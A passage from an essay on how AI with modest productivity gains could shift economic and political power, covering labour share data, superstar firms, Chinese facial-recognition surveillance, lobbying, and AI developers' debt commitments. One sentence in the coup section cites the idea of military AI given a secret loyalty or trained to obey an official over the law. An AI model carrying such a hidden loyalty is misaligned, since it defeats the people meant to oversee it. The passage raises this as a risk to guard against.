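Small differences in returns would then widen the gap. Suppose one family earns 7% a year on its investments and another earns 5%, and both reinvest everything. After 50 years, the first family's wealth has grown 29-fold and the second's 11-fold. In the past, people without capital could catch up by earning wages. Poor countries had a similar opportunity, because imported machines made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to lose this opportunity too, which would leave countries with little capital behind even if AI were cheap everywhere.

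Even if many companies sell AI, the profits can still go to a small group of owners. If 100 companies each had 1% of the market, the market concentration index would be only 100 out of a possible 10,000. But if the richest 1% of households owned all 100 companies, those households would still receive all the profits.

### Replies to the ownership argument

Trammell and Patel agree that their conclusion fails if some important work still needs people, because labour's share of income could then rise. Their argument is about what happens once no such work is left, and they do not say when that will be.

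Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises a reply from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines replaced most farm labour. This is a good reason to expect new jobs while AI has important weaknesses, but a poor reply to the case Trammell and Patel describe, because AI that could replace all labour could do the new jobs too.

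Thompson also finds it contradictory to imagine that AI dominates everything while property laws stay the same. He is probably right that such a large change would put property rights under pressure. A government might seize AI companies and share out their income, or a small group might seize them and keep it. Neither would restore workers' bargaining power, so weaker property rights would put today's owners at risk without making everyone else safer.

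The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the debate mixes up several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Fast wear can greatly reduce what owners gain. If a $100 chip earns $30 a year but loses $25 of its value, its owner is only $5 better off. So even if capital received nearly all income before subtracting this loss, its owners would gain much less than that share suggests, though still more than people who own no capital.

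Trammell and Patel propose a highly progressive global tax on capital. It would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their investments to a country with lower taxes. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) instead recommends policies that spread ownership more widely. Shares can give people votes as well as income, so wide ownership could protect them better than a government payment that the next government might cut. Small shareholders would still need some way to act together, since each has almost no influence over a company alone.

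A large class of owners would also be less dangerous in some ways than a single dominant developer. One per cent of Americans is more than three million people. They would disagree about many things and could hardly organise a secret coup. But most of them would benefit from lower taxes on capital, and none would have to worry about a strike. Workers therefore have the best chance of winning a share of ownership while employers and governments still need their labour.

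## Workers, owners and dominant firms when the gain is modest

If AI is only a productivity tool, employers will go on needing workers. That suggests a reassuring argument:

1. If AI only assists people, labour stays scarce.
2. If labour stays scarce, wages and workers' bargaining power hold.
3. Economic power therefore stays where it was.

A tool that only assists people does keep labour scarce, but the rest of the argument is much weaker. Since about 2000, US workers have received a falling share of output and large firms have gained ground, even though computers and the internet brought no lasting growth boom.

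### Assistance and automation

Even a tool that only assists people can put some of them out of work. If it helps each of ten support agents handle 25% more calls, and customers call no more often than before, eight agents can do the work. Whether the other two can find work elsewhere depends on the demand for labour in the whole economy.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) find that a technology that makes people more productive at everything they already do raises demand for labour if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is greater than one minus the labour share. They put the elasticity at about 0.8. With a labour share of 60%, the threshold is 0.4, well below their estimate, so such a technology would raise demand for labour.

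Automation is different because a machine takes over tasks that people did, and even a productivity tool sometimes does this. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish two effects. The displacement effect is workers' loss of those tasks. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour in other tasks that arises because production has become cheaper.

### So-so automation

Suppose a worker does a task for $100. A machine that does it for $95 and one that does it for $20 would both displace the worker, but the first saves only $5, while the second saves $80 that somebody can spend on things other people make. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the first "so-so technologies", and think they threaten workers more than much more productive ones do. Acemoglu's example for the World Economic Forum (2020) is the self-checkout, where shoppers do the cashier's work themselves. The shop saves a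 little money, but the job takes as much effort as before.

The simplest version of their model shows how much the saving matters. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of output, and AI takes over tasks that account for $1 of that $60. Suppose also that the displaced workers find other jobs and customers keep spending the same share of their money on each task.

| Saving on the automated tasks | Change in workers' total pay at first | Change after companies have invested in more equipment |
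|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| 50% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| 80% | −0.1% | +2.8% |
| 90% | +0.6% | +4.0% |

AI displaces the same amount of labour in every row, including the row for the so-so machine, which brings almost no gain. In each case the labour share falls from 60% to 59%. At first, total pay falls unless AI cuts the cost of the tasks by at least about 81%. Investment eventually makes up the loss, because workers with more equipment produce more, but this can take years.

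AI can be either kind of technology. An agent that finishes a job alone may cost a few cents, which would put it in the bottom row. An agent that staff have to supervise and correct may save very little, as in the Alibaba trial, where chats became only 3% shorter. Who gets the saving depends on the price. A developer with no rivals could charge $95 for a job that costs it $2 to run. Its owners would collect nearly all of the saving, so the technology would be so-so for everyone else. Competition among AI sellers therefore helps workers whose tasks AI cannot do, though it hurts those who compete with AI directly.

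Workers' other protection is the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how this has changed in the United States:

| Yearly rate | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 2.4% | 1.54% |
| Labour demand lost to automation | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Labour demand gained from new tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth in total pay per person | 2.5% | 1.33% |

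In the first period, new tasks replaced almost exactly the labour demand that automation removed. In the second, they replaced only half of it, while growth slowed. By 2017 the shift had reduced labour demand by about 10%. So automation can weaken workers when growth is poor, and slow growth makes the effect worse because less new demand offsets the displacement.

These estimates are indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo counted falls in an industry's labour share that wages and equipment costs could not explain as automation, and unexplained rises as new tasks. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs showed larger shifts against labour, which supports their interpretation. But a company that raises its prices without automating anything also lowers its labour share, and they acknowledge that their method could misclassify that fall as automation.

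### A record low that AI did not cause

Employers still need workers, but US workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses other than farms in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) puts the share at around 63% for much of the post-war period. If workers still received 63% of today's output, their average pay would be about 20% higher.

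Over the past year, hourly compensation rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4% and nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7%. Wages can therefore rise while workers' share of output falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes a model in which automation raises wages but shifts income towards the owners of capital, as long as AI and workers complement each other. In this model, wages fall only if AI can substitute perfectly for labour.

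Most of the labour share's fall to its record low came too early to blame on AI. Grossman and Oberfield note in a column that the share began its long decline in the early 2000s and had reached about 56% by 2013. It fell again after the pandemic, to 1.6 percentage points below its earlier level. The New York Fed economists found that this fall resembled those in earlier recoveries and that it happened within industries, not simply because output had moved to industries that employ few people.

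Economists also have other explanations for the recent rise in productivity. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026). Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credits heavy investment in equipment and research. He adds that workers who found better jobs after the pandemic have stayed in them long enough to become good at them (Marketplace, *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up*, 2026).

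AI may have contributed to the latest dip in the labour share, which fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to 52.8% in the second (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). But the drop is too small and too recent to tell us much, and the New York Fed's industry comparison ends in 2024, so it cannot show whether AI played a part.

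Part of the long decline is also a matter of accounting. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, describe several disputes over how to measure it:

- US statisticians used to treat software and other intellectual property as an ordinary expense. They now count it as investment, which adds to measured output but not to pay. Under the old rules the labour share would be low, but within the range of the past century.
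- Somebody has to decide how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the shop. One study traced about a third of the apparent decline to the official method for doing this, combined with a fall in self-employment.
- Computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly. If economists subtract this loss from output, labour's share of what remains also looks less unusual.

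These corrections overlap, so together they do not explain the whole decline. Most economists still think the decline is real, but a fall of ten points probably overstates what workers have lost.

### Superstar firms

One explanation is that the most productive firms have taken over more of each industry. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, start from a simple relationship:

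labour share of a firm = importance of labour in production ÷ markup

The markup is the firm's price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose the importance of labour is 0.7 at every firm in an industry. An ordinary firm that sells at cost pays its workers 70% of the value it adds. A "superstar" firm that charges 40% above cost pays them 0.7 ÷ 1.4 = 50%. If superstars produce 20% of the industry's output, the industry's labour share is 66%. If they grow to produce 60%, it falls to 58%, even though no firm has reduced its labour share.

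Autor and colleagues tested this on US census data for 676 industries between 1982 and 2012. The largest firms' share of sales rose in most industries, and the labour share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. In manufacturing, a ten-point rise in the sales share of the 20 largest firms was associated with a fall of about 2.3 points in the labour share. Most of the overall decline came from the growth of firms with low labour shares, while the labour share at the average firm changed much less. This is consistent with the New York Fed's finding, because firms can take sales from rivals in the same industry without any shift between industries.

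Information technology may have helped the largest firms grow. Walmart spent heavily on systems that track its stock and deliveries, which a small chain could hardly afford. Like an AI model, such a system costs little to extend once built, so the largest retailer gets the most from it. Large firms could also expand their sales without hiring proportionally more workers. Yet computers remained an ordinary tool, since the productivity boom of the late 1990s did not last.

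It is less clear how much of the decline superstar firms explain. On average, the 20 largest firms in a manufacturing industry gained 0.87 points of market share every five years. At the rate above, this would lower the labour share by about 0.2 points, but it fell by 2.2. So the measured rise in concentration directly accounts for only about a tenth of the fall in manufacturing. Superstar firms could explain more than this, because output can also move towards firms with low labour shares without making the top 20 much bigger, but other causes could still account for much of the fall.

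Economists have proposed many of them:

| Proposed cause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cheaper equipment led firms to replace workers | Most estimates suggest that equipment does not substitute for labour easily enough |
| Competition from China and offshoring | The labour share also fell in retail and wholesale trade, which face little foreign competition |
| Weaker unions | The share fell in countries with very different unions and labour laws |
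| Weak enforcement of competition law | Europe, with stricter authorities, shows similar trends |
| Slower productivity growth | It is hard to tell which way the influence runs |

The last of these matters most if the gains from AI are small. *The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017) explores whether slow growth could itself have lowered the labour share, using a model in which people choose how much to learn and equipment is most useful to skilled workers. If slow growth did lower it, weak gains from AI would not restore workers' position and might erode it further.

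Grossman and Oberfield note that the proposed causes of the fall in the labour share, taken together, would account for several times the actual decline. Many studies compare industries, which cannot show how a change affects wages across the whole economy. Several of the causes may also result from the same underlying change, and researchers have paid less attention to forces that push the labour share up. Grossman and Oberfield conclude that nobody firmly understands why it fell, and they doubt that it will keep falling.

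The past few decades show that ordinary growth does not guarantee workers a stable share of income, but they do not prove that a productivity tool shifts income to owners.

### Why newcomers and large firms can both gain most

AI seems to help weaker workers most, which might favour equality. *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Unger, 2023) cites a study of 5,000 customer-support workers in which the newest and least skilled gained most from an AI assistant. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr describes a similar result for writing. Professionals finished short reports 40% faster with AI, the quality rose by 18%, and those who had done worst without it improved most.

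Larger firms, however, seem to gain most from investing in AI, according to a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues that Agyekum summarises. The study found that firms that invested in AI grew faster, mainly by creating new products. It measured investment by the AI skills of a firm's employees, so the result may apply more to companies that build their own AI than to those that rent a chatbot.

Both findings can be true because one compares workers who do the same job and the other compares firms. Suppose an experienced worker completes ten tasks a day and a newcomer six. A large firm builds AI into its systems, which raises the experienced worker's output to 10.5 and the newcomer's to eight. A small competitor has the same kinds of workers but no AI.

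Inside the large firm, the gap between the two workers shrinks from 4 tasks a day to 2.5. But together they now complete 18.5 tasks a day, while an equivalent pair at the small firm still completes 16. The large firm is now more productive than its competitor, so it can undercut the small firm on price and take its customers.

The newcomer may not earn any more, because she completes eight tasks only with her employer's AI and would still complete six at the small firm. Her employer can retain her by paying slightly more than the small firm would, and keep the rest of the gain. If the small firm had the same AI, she would be worth more there too, and the two firms would have to compete for her. Workers' pay therefore depends both on how much AI helps each worker and on how many employers have good AI.

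Her experienced colleague is now easier to replace, because a newcomer who used to do 60% of his work can now do 76% of it. His skill can become less scarce even while labour as a whole stays scarce, so scarce labour does not protect every worker's bargaining power. This can happen even if AI does not take over any tasks.

The experiments measured people who already had a job, so they cannot show whether employers will keep hiring newcomers for such jobs when AI can do much of a beginner's work. According to Reuters, Barr told an audience at Yale in November that AI already seemed to be replacing some younger, less experienced workers, although it had displaced relatively few people overall.

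Whether smaller firms can catch up is uncertain. They could never rent Walmart's systems, but they can rent the same AI models as their largest competitors for a few cents per job. They still have to connect the models to their data and reorganise the work, and a large firm can spread that cost over more sales. Brynjolfsson and Unger imagine open models giving small businesses technology they could not otherwise afford. They also describe a future in which AI stays mostly inside large firms, replaces people without doing the work much better, and adds little to growth. Without deliberate policy, they think this second kind of future is more likely.

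### Which shifts in economic power need a large gain

Even if AI adds little to total output, it can shift a lot of income from one group to another. If the labour share of a $30 trillion economy falls by one percentage point, $300 billion a year moves from workers to owners. That is more than the $200 billion a year that Acemoglu's estimate implies AI will add to US output after a decade. Most of the $300 billion would go to people who are already well off, since the poorer half of US households own less than 3% of the country's wealth, as Barr notes.

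| Change in economic power | Does it need a large gain in output? |
|---|---|
| Workers in one occupation lose bargaining power | No. A machine that is 5% cheaper is enough, and so is a tool that makes their skill easier to replace. |
| Income moves from workers to owners | No. This happened in the United States during decades of ordinary growth. |
| A few firms come to dominate an industry | No. They only have to be better than their competitors. |
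| Employers stop needing most workers | No, but AI would have to do most work, so it would no longer be a productivity tool. |
| AI developers earn the trillions that their valuations require | Yes, unless they take over the profits of other industries. |
| Owners' total income grows several times over | Yes. |

The last row follows from arithmetic. Owners now receive 47.3% of the output of US businesses other than farms. If output did not grow and the labour share fell to 45%, owners' income would rise by 16%. Even if workers received nothing, it would little more than double.

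## Governments, voters and force when the gain is modest

Governments need people to pay taxes, work, run the administration and fight, and people who can refuse have some leverage even over a dictator. If AI is only a productivity tool, people keep most of this leverage. But a government can gain a lot of power from AI that adds almost nothing to economic output, because watching and silencing people costs little compared with the size of an economy.

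### Why rulers need people

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens. A state that needed educated workers paid for schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Autocrats also depend on officials to collect taxes and run prisons, and on soldiers to fire on crowds, and these people can delay or refuse. In her 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar adds that governments have a simpler reason to keep people healthy and contented, because such people produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel.

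A government funded by oil needs its citizens less, because it does not have to tax them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace workers would put every government in this position. If AI companies supplied the money, schools would bring the government no return, so it would have little reason to fund them. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

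Norway is also the best-known exception. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. A government can therefore stay responsive even when it depends less on taxpayers.

Rulers' dependence on workers also does not guarantee the workers' freedom. Serfs and slaves were indispensable to their rulers. Workers have leverage only if they can collectively refuse to work, and a ruler who can identify the organisers of a strike can take that leverage away without replacing any workers.

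### What a modest gain rules out

Hadshar describes a country or company that grows so much faster than everyone else that it ends up with over 99% of the world's resources. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output, about the share of the largest economy today, and the rest of the world grows by 2% a year.

| The country's annual growth | Years until it has half of world output | Years until it has 99% |
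|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 75 | 390 |
| 10% | 15 | 75 |
| 30% | 5 | 23 |

At 3.5%, the upper limit of ordinary growth, rivals would have almost four centuries to copy what the leader was doing, so this route is effectively closed when the gain is modest.

A modest gain also leaves governments dependent on ordinary taxpayers. Suppose a government collects a third of output in tax, AI raises output by 3% over a decade, and the whole gain becomes company profit taxed at 25%. The new revenue is 0.75% of output, or about 2% of what the government collects. If 10% of output also moved from wages to profits, the tax on those profits would supply a further 7 or 8%. With existing corporate taxes, the total would be about a fifth of revenue, a smaller share than Norway gets from oil.

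Using an AI workforce to seize a government also becomes harder. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even today's dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. As long as AI needs people to supervise it and do what it cannot, plotters have to recruit those people, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot.

But this protection has a gap, because a productivity tool that leaves people necessary to most work could still replace them in the few occupations a coup depends on. If soldiers and police make up 2% of a country's workers, a government could replace all of them with machines while the other 98% kept their jobs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who does this with drones and robots that follow every order and suppress uprisings. Hadshar adds that somebody could train military AI to obey an official instead of the law, give it a secret loyalty, or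 hack it.

No government has a fully automated army today. Robots that could police a city could probably do many other jobs too, so a fully automated force might not arrive long before large changes in the rest of the economy. A partly automated force could arrive much sooner, and a small force can be enough, as in Dahomey.

### Why GDP is a poor measure of power

Economists who estimate AI's effect on growth weight each task by its share of total cost. This makes sense for estimating output, but a task that accounts for little of the cost can still matter a great deal to a ruler.

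Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on internal security, and AI halves the cost of the work. If the government keeps the same level of security and frees the savings for other uses, output rises once, by about 1%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little to notice. If the government instead keeps the same budget, it can watch twice as many people. Measured GDP may then not rise at all, because statisticians value much government output by its cost.

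| Cut in the cost of security work | Rise in output if the government saves the money | People it can watch if it keeps the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 2 times as many |
| 90% | 1.8% | 10 times as many |
| 99% | 1.98% | 100 times as many |

The economic gain can never exceed 2%, but the number of people the government can watch has no such limit. For some tasks, even the last row is an underestimate. A model can read the messages of 50 million people for about $10,000 a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000 words, so the same job would take more than 300,000 people, any of whom could warn a friend or talk to a journalist.

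AI that reads people's messages can help a government find its opponents, but officers still have to question and arrest them. Suppose half of the security budget pays for finding opponents and half for questioning and arresting them. If AI made the finding free, the same budget could deal with only twice as many opponents. Bottlenecks therefore limit repression as well as growth, except where fear makes arrests unnecessary. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) links mass surveillance to self-censorship and lower political engagement, which can happen without any arrests.

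### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI can strengthen political control comes from purchases by Chinese security agencies. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They identified the contracts that local police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

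They first asked whether unrest led to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture, a district usually centred on a city, was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra incidents, against an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

A local slump or some other factor might have caused both the unrest and the police purchases, so the researchers used the weather to predict unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens in a particular place, but it should not otherwise affect what the police buy months later. Unrest predicted this way had an effect of 0.35 to 0.38, larger than the original estimate. This figure depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24, which is still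 larger than the original estimate.

Places with more unrest bought more of the technology, which made it harder to tell whether it worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much extra unrest favourable weather brought in places with different amounts of AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by a quarter, for example from eight extra incidents to six. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half, while cameras alone made no difference.

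AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. This makes it less likely that the result arises only because well-run cities have both more technology and fewer protests. The estimate of a quarter is still rather uncertain. It falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level in the simplest version, but is significant in some versions with more controls.

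Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Patrol officers can refuse an order. Facial recognition had therefore begun to make the state less dependent on people in one of the occupations that matter most for political control, years before anyone could have seen AI's effect in national growth figures.

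The companies also benefited. Within two years of its first security contract from a place with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected (an increase of nearly 49%), including some for private customers. Political control and innovation can therefore reinforce each other, because the state funds improvements in AI that it can then buy.

The researchers do not conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They could not assign the technology to cities at random, and they had to count unrest from news reports, which a government can censor. Censorship probably does not explain the pattern, because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. The data end before ChatGPT, so they can't be used to measure what language models add.

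### Protest since then

Surveillance has not ended protest in China. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 incidents of dissent in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. Workers led more than half of the protests in the last quarter, and protests over unpaid wages reached a new peak.

In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence from China ambiguous. They point out that the large protests against COVID lockdowns in 2022 spread despite heavy surveillance, and that the Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Surveillance may even create some of the distrust that leads people to protest. This is a good argument against the view that AI has made protest impossible, but it does not refute *AI-tocracy*, because there might have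 been even more protests without the technology.

Such counts are also becoming harder to interpret, because censorship hides protests from researchers as well as from people who might have joined in. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) lists 846 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier. Freedom House attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February, after which posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by about half. Censors were already removing protest posts before the campaign. Two thirds of the 2,970 that Freedom House examined from the second half of 2025 had disappeared.

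### Surveillance for sale

Other governments can buy China's surveillance AI. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. The purchases may not have caused the deterioration, since a government planning a crackdown has reasons both to buy cameras and to weaken the courts.

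Mature democracies made more of these deals, an average of 18.2 each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Yet the researchers found no decline in election quality in mature democracies that bought from China. The effect of surveillance AI on a ruler's power seems to depend heavily on whether anyone can stop the ruler from misusing it.

Carrozza and colleagues therefore worry most about countries between democracy and autocracy. China took decades to build its system of control, but a government without one can now buy important parts of it ready-made. According to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), a study published in March found that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Nigeria spent over $470 million of this, or about $2 per inhabitant. These figures don't measure how well the systems work,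 but spending this low would hardly be visible in GDP even if they worked perfectly.

Some governments may not need a special system. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that widely available language models can classify texts, analyse social networks and write code, and that surveillance systems already use these abilities. One Chinese system reportedly flags people for intervention on uncertain statistical grounds. A security service may tolerate an error rate that would ruin a commercial product, because it can question a hundred innocent people to find one organiser. Unreliability, one of the main things slowing AI's spread through the economy, may therefore slow repression much less.

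### Influence campaigns and political money

AI can also help people gain power by persuasion. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation had used its models to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States, and that mainstream news sites in Latin America had published some of them. This shows that AI can help propaganda reach readers, but not that the articles changed their minds.

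Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better at persuasion than trained people, but a UK government study found AI models more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats. This effect may shrink in an election, because few voters will have a long conversation with a party's chatbot and other parties can use similar models. Small effects could decide a close election, but they are a weak basis for lasting control.

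Lobbyists need to persuade far fewer people than election campaigns do. 80,000 Hours describes how AI might tailor a lobbying campaign to each member of Congress, including offers of money and expert help with re-election. Hadshar presents this as speculation and notes that people may already be fairly good at resisting manipulation.

The AI industry is already spending money on politics, and such spending does not depend on a large gain from AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. That is almost $190,000 for every voting member of Congress, but less than 0.1% of the $130 billion that OpenAI reportedly holds.

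AI companies do not all want the same laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. When companies disagree, their spending partly cancels out, so having many developers gives the public some protection. It gives much less protection on issues where the companies' interests align, such as taxes on capital. Companies can also get results without paying for elections, as in the dispute over Chinese open-weight models.

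### Limits on cheaper control

Journalists, opposition parties and courts can use AI too. A newspaper can search a million leaked documents, and a judge can check whether the police had proper grounds for each of ten thousand searches. But the government has the camera feeds, phone records and identity databases, and it can force companies to hand over more data. Its critics can get similar software by using an open-weight model, but they don't get the same data. Equal access to AI therefore helps most in countries where the law already makes the government disclose what it does.

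Strong institutions are a better reason for optimism. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. The evidence on oil and imported surveillance also suggests that countries with strong institutions can withstand things that damage countries with weaker institutions.

That protection depends on the institutions staying strong. Drago and Laine point out that global freedom had declined for 19 years in a row by 2024. Carrozza and colleagues warn that a facial recognition system is hard to remove once a government has connected it to its identity database. A careful government may build the system for ordinary policing and leave it to a successor who wants to use it to find opponents.

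Countries could keep people in the jobs that limit a ruler's power. A law might require human officers to approve arrests and human soldiers to control weapons. This would cost little because automating these jobs adds little to GDP. In the earlier example, a country that refused to automate its internal security would give up about 1% of output. But Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to push states towards automation, and a country with hostile neighbours may not accept a slower army. The law would also have to be enforced by the government, which would have the strongest motive to break it.

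## What a collapse in AI investment would do to ownership

If AI raises output only modestly, the companies that develop it may not earn enough to pay for the datacentres they have ordered. The datacentres and models would still exist but might change owners. After earlier investment booms, a few owners sometimes took over an industry, and sometimes newcomers got cheap access to it.

### From fixed payments to new owners

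A company gets into this kind of trouble when it commits to large future payments and its revenue then grows more slowly than it expected. It first spends its savings, then asks investors for more money. If they refuse, it has to sell itself, give shares to its creditors, or go bankrupt.

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives an early figure for Anthropic's commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade, owed to six partners. According to Peterson, Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of this or must pay it even if it leaves the computers idle. A later filing put the total at $900.9 billion through 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

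After the first 12 months, these commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by more than 70% to cover the average payment, before paying salaries. That would take less than six months at the third quarter's growth rate, but almost six years at 10% a year. Amodei says the company plans for a growth rate that it expects to exceed nine times out of ten.

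For now Anthropic has too few computers but plenty of money. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, partly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than a long contract. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts its November share sale at $81.3 billion, which brings its funds to more than $200 billion.

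OpenAI looks weaker. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second. The loss is an adjusted figure, which may explain why it is lower than the $13.5 billion Landymore gave in December. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year. OpenAI has lowered the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. Even so, the $130 billion it reportedly holds would last about three years at next year's rate.

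A fall in a company's valuation can change who owns it long before it runs out of money. In November OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that price, $40 billion buys about 3% of the company. If the valuation fell by 90%, the same sum would buy 32%, and raising another $40 billion on the same terms the next year would bring the new investors' share to 54%.

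Anthropic's founders are better protected, because their special share carries half of the general votes however many ordinary shares the company sells. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. But creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, and the largest creditors would probably be Anthropic's computing suppliers. The company has promised Google's cloud business alone about $121 billion. A supplier could accept less money in return for more control.

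### How trouble could spread

One company's failure could weaken many others. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one market is increasingly likely to reach others. Financing is circular when a supplier invests in its own customer. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which buys computing from Amazon. Grogan notes that this stake was worth $60.6 billion by February 2026. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a large customer and most of the value of its stake.

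The largest cloud companies and a few similar firms, known as hyperscalers, are also borrowing heavily. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and other commitments, such as leases and guarantees, come to just over $4 trillion, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). That total is the most they might have to pay, and much of it is for datacentres they will use.

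Smaller datacentre companies would probably fail first. Some of CoreWeave's bonds recently sold for 74 cents per dollar of debt, which gave buyers a return of about 18% a year. Investors demand that much only when they see a serious risk of default. A company that has to borrow at 18% will struggle to refinance its loans as they fall due, even if its datacentres are full.

### Railways: from many companies to seven groups

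American railway companies financed much of their construction with bonds and had to pay the interest no matter how few trains they ran. Many built competing lines between the same cities. Running one more train cost little compared with building the line, so rivals cut their fares and freight rates until none of them could pay the interest.

After a financial panic in 1893, American railroads with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Courts kept the trains running while bankers negotiated with the bondholders. J. P. Morgan, the most powerful of the bankers, typically persuaded bondholders to swap some of their bonds for shares, which reduced the railroads' fixed payments. He then put the votes of those shares in a trust that he and a few associates controlled. At the Southern Railway, which he assembled from bankrupt lines in 1894, three trustees held the votes until 1914.

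The railroads then merged, partly to end the price wars. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of US track. Consolidation took longer in Britain, where the railway boom came in the 1840s. Parliament completed it in 1923 by merging about 120 companies into four.

### Telecoms: cheap cables for newcomers

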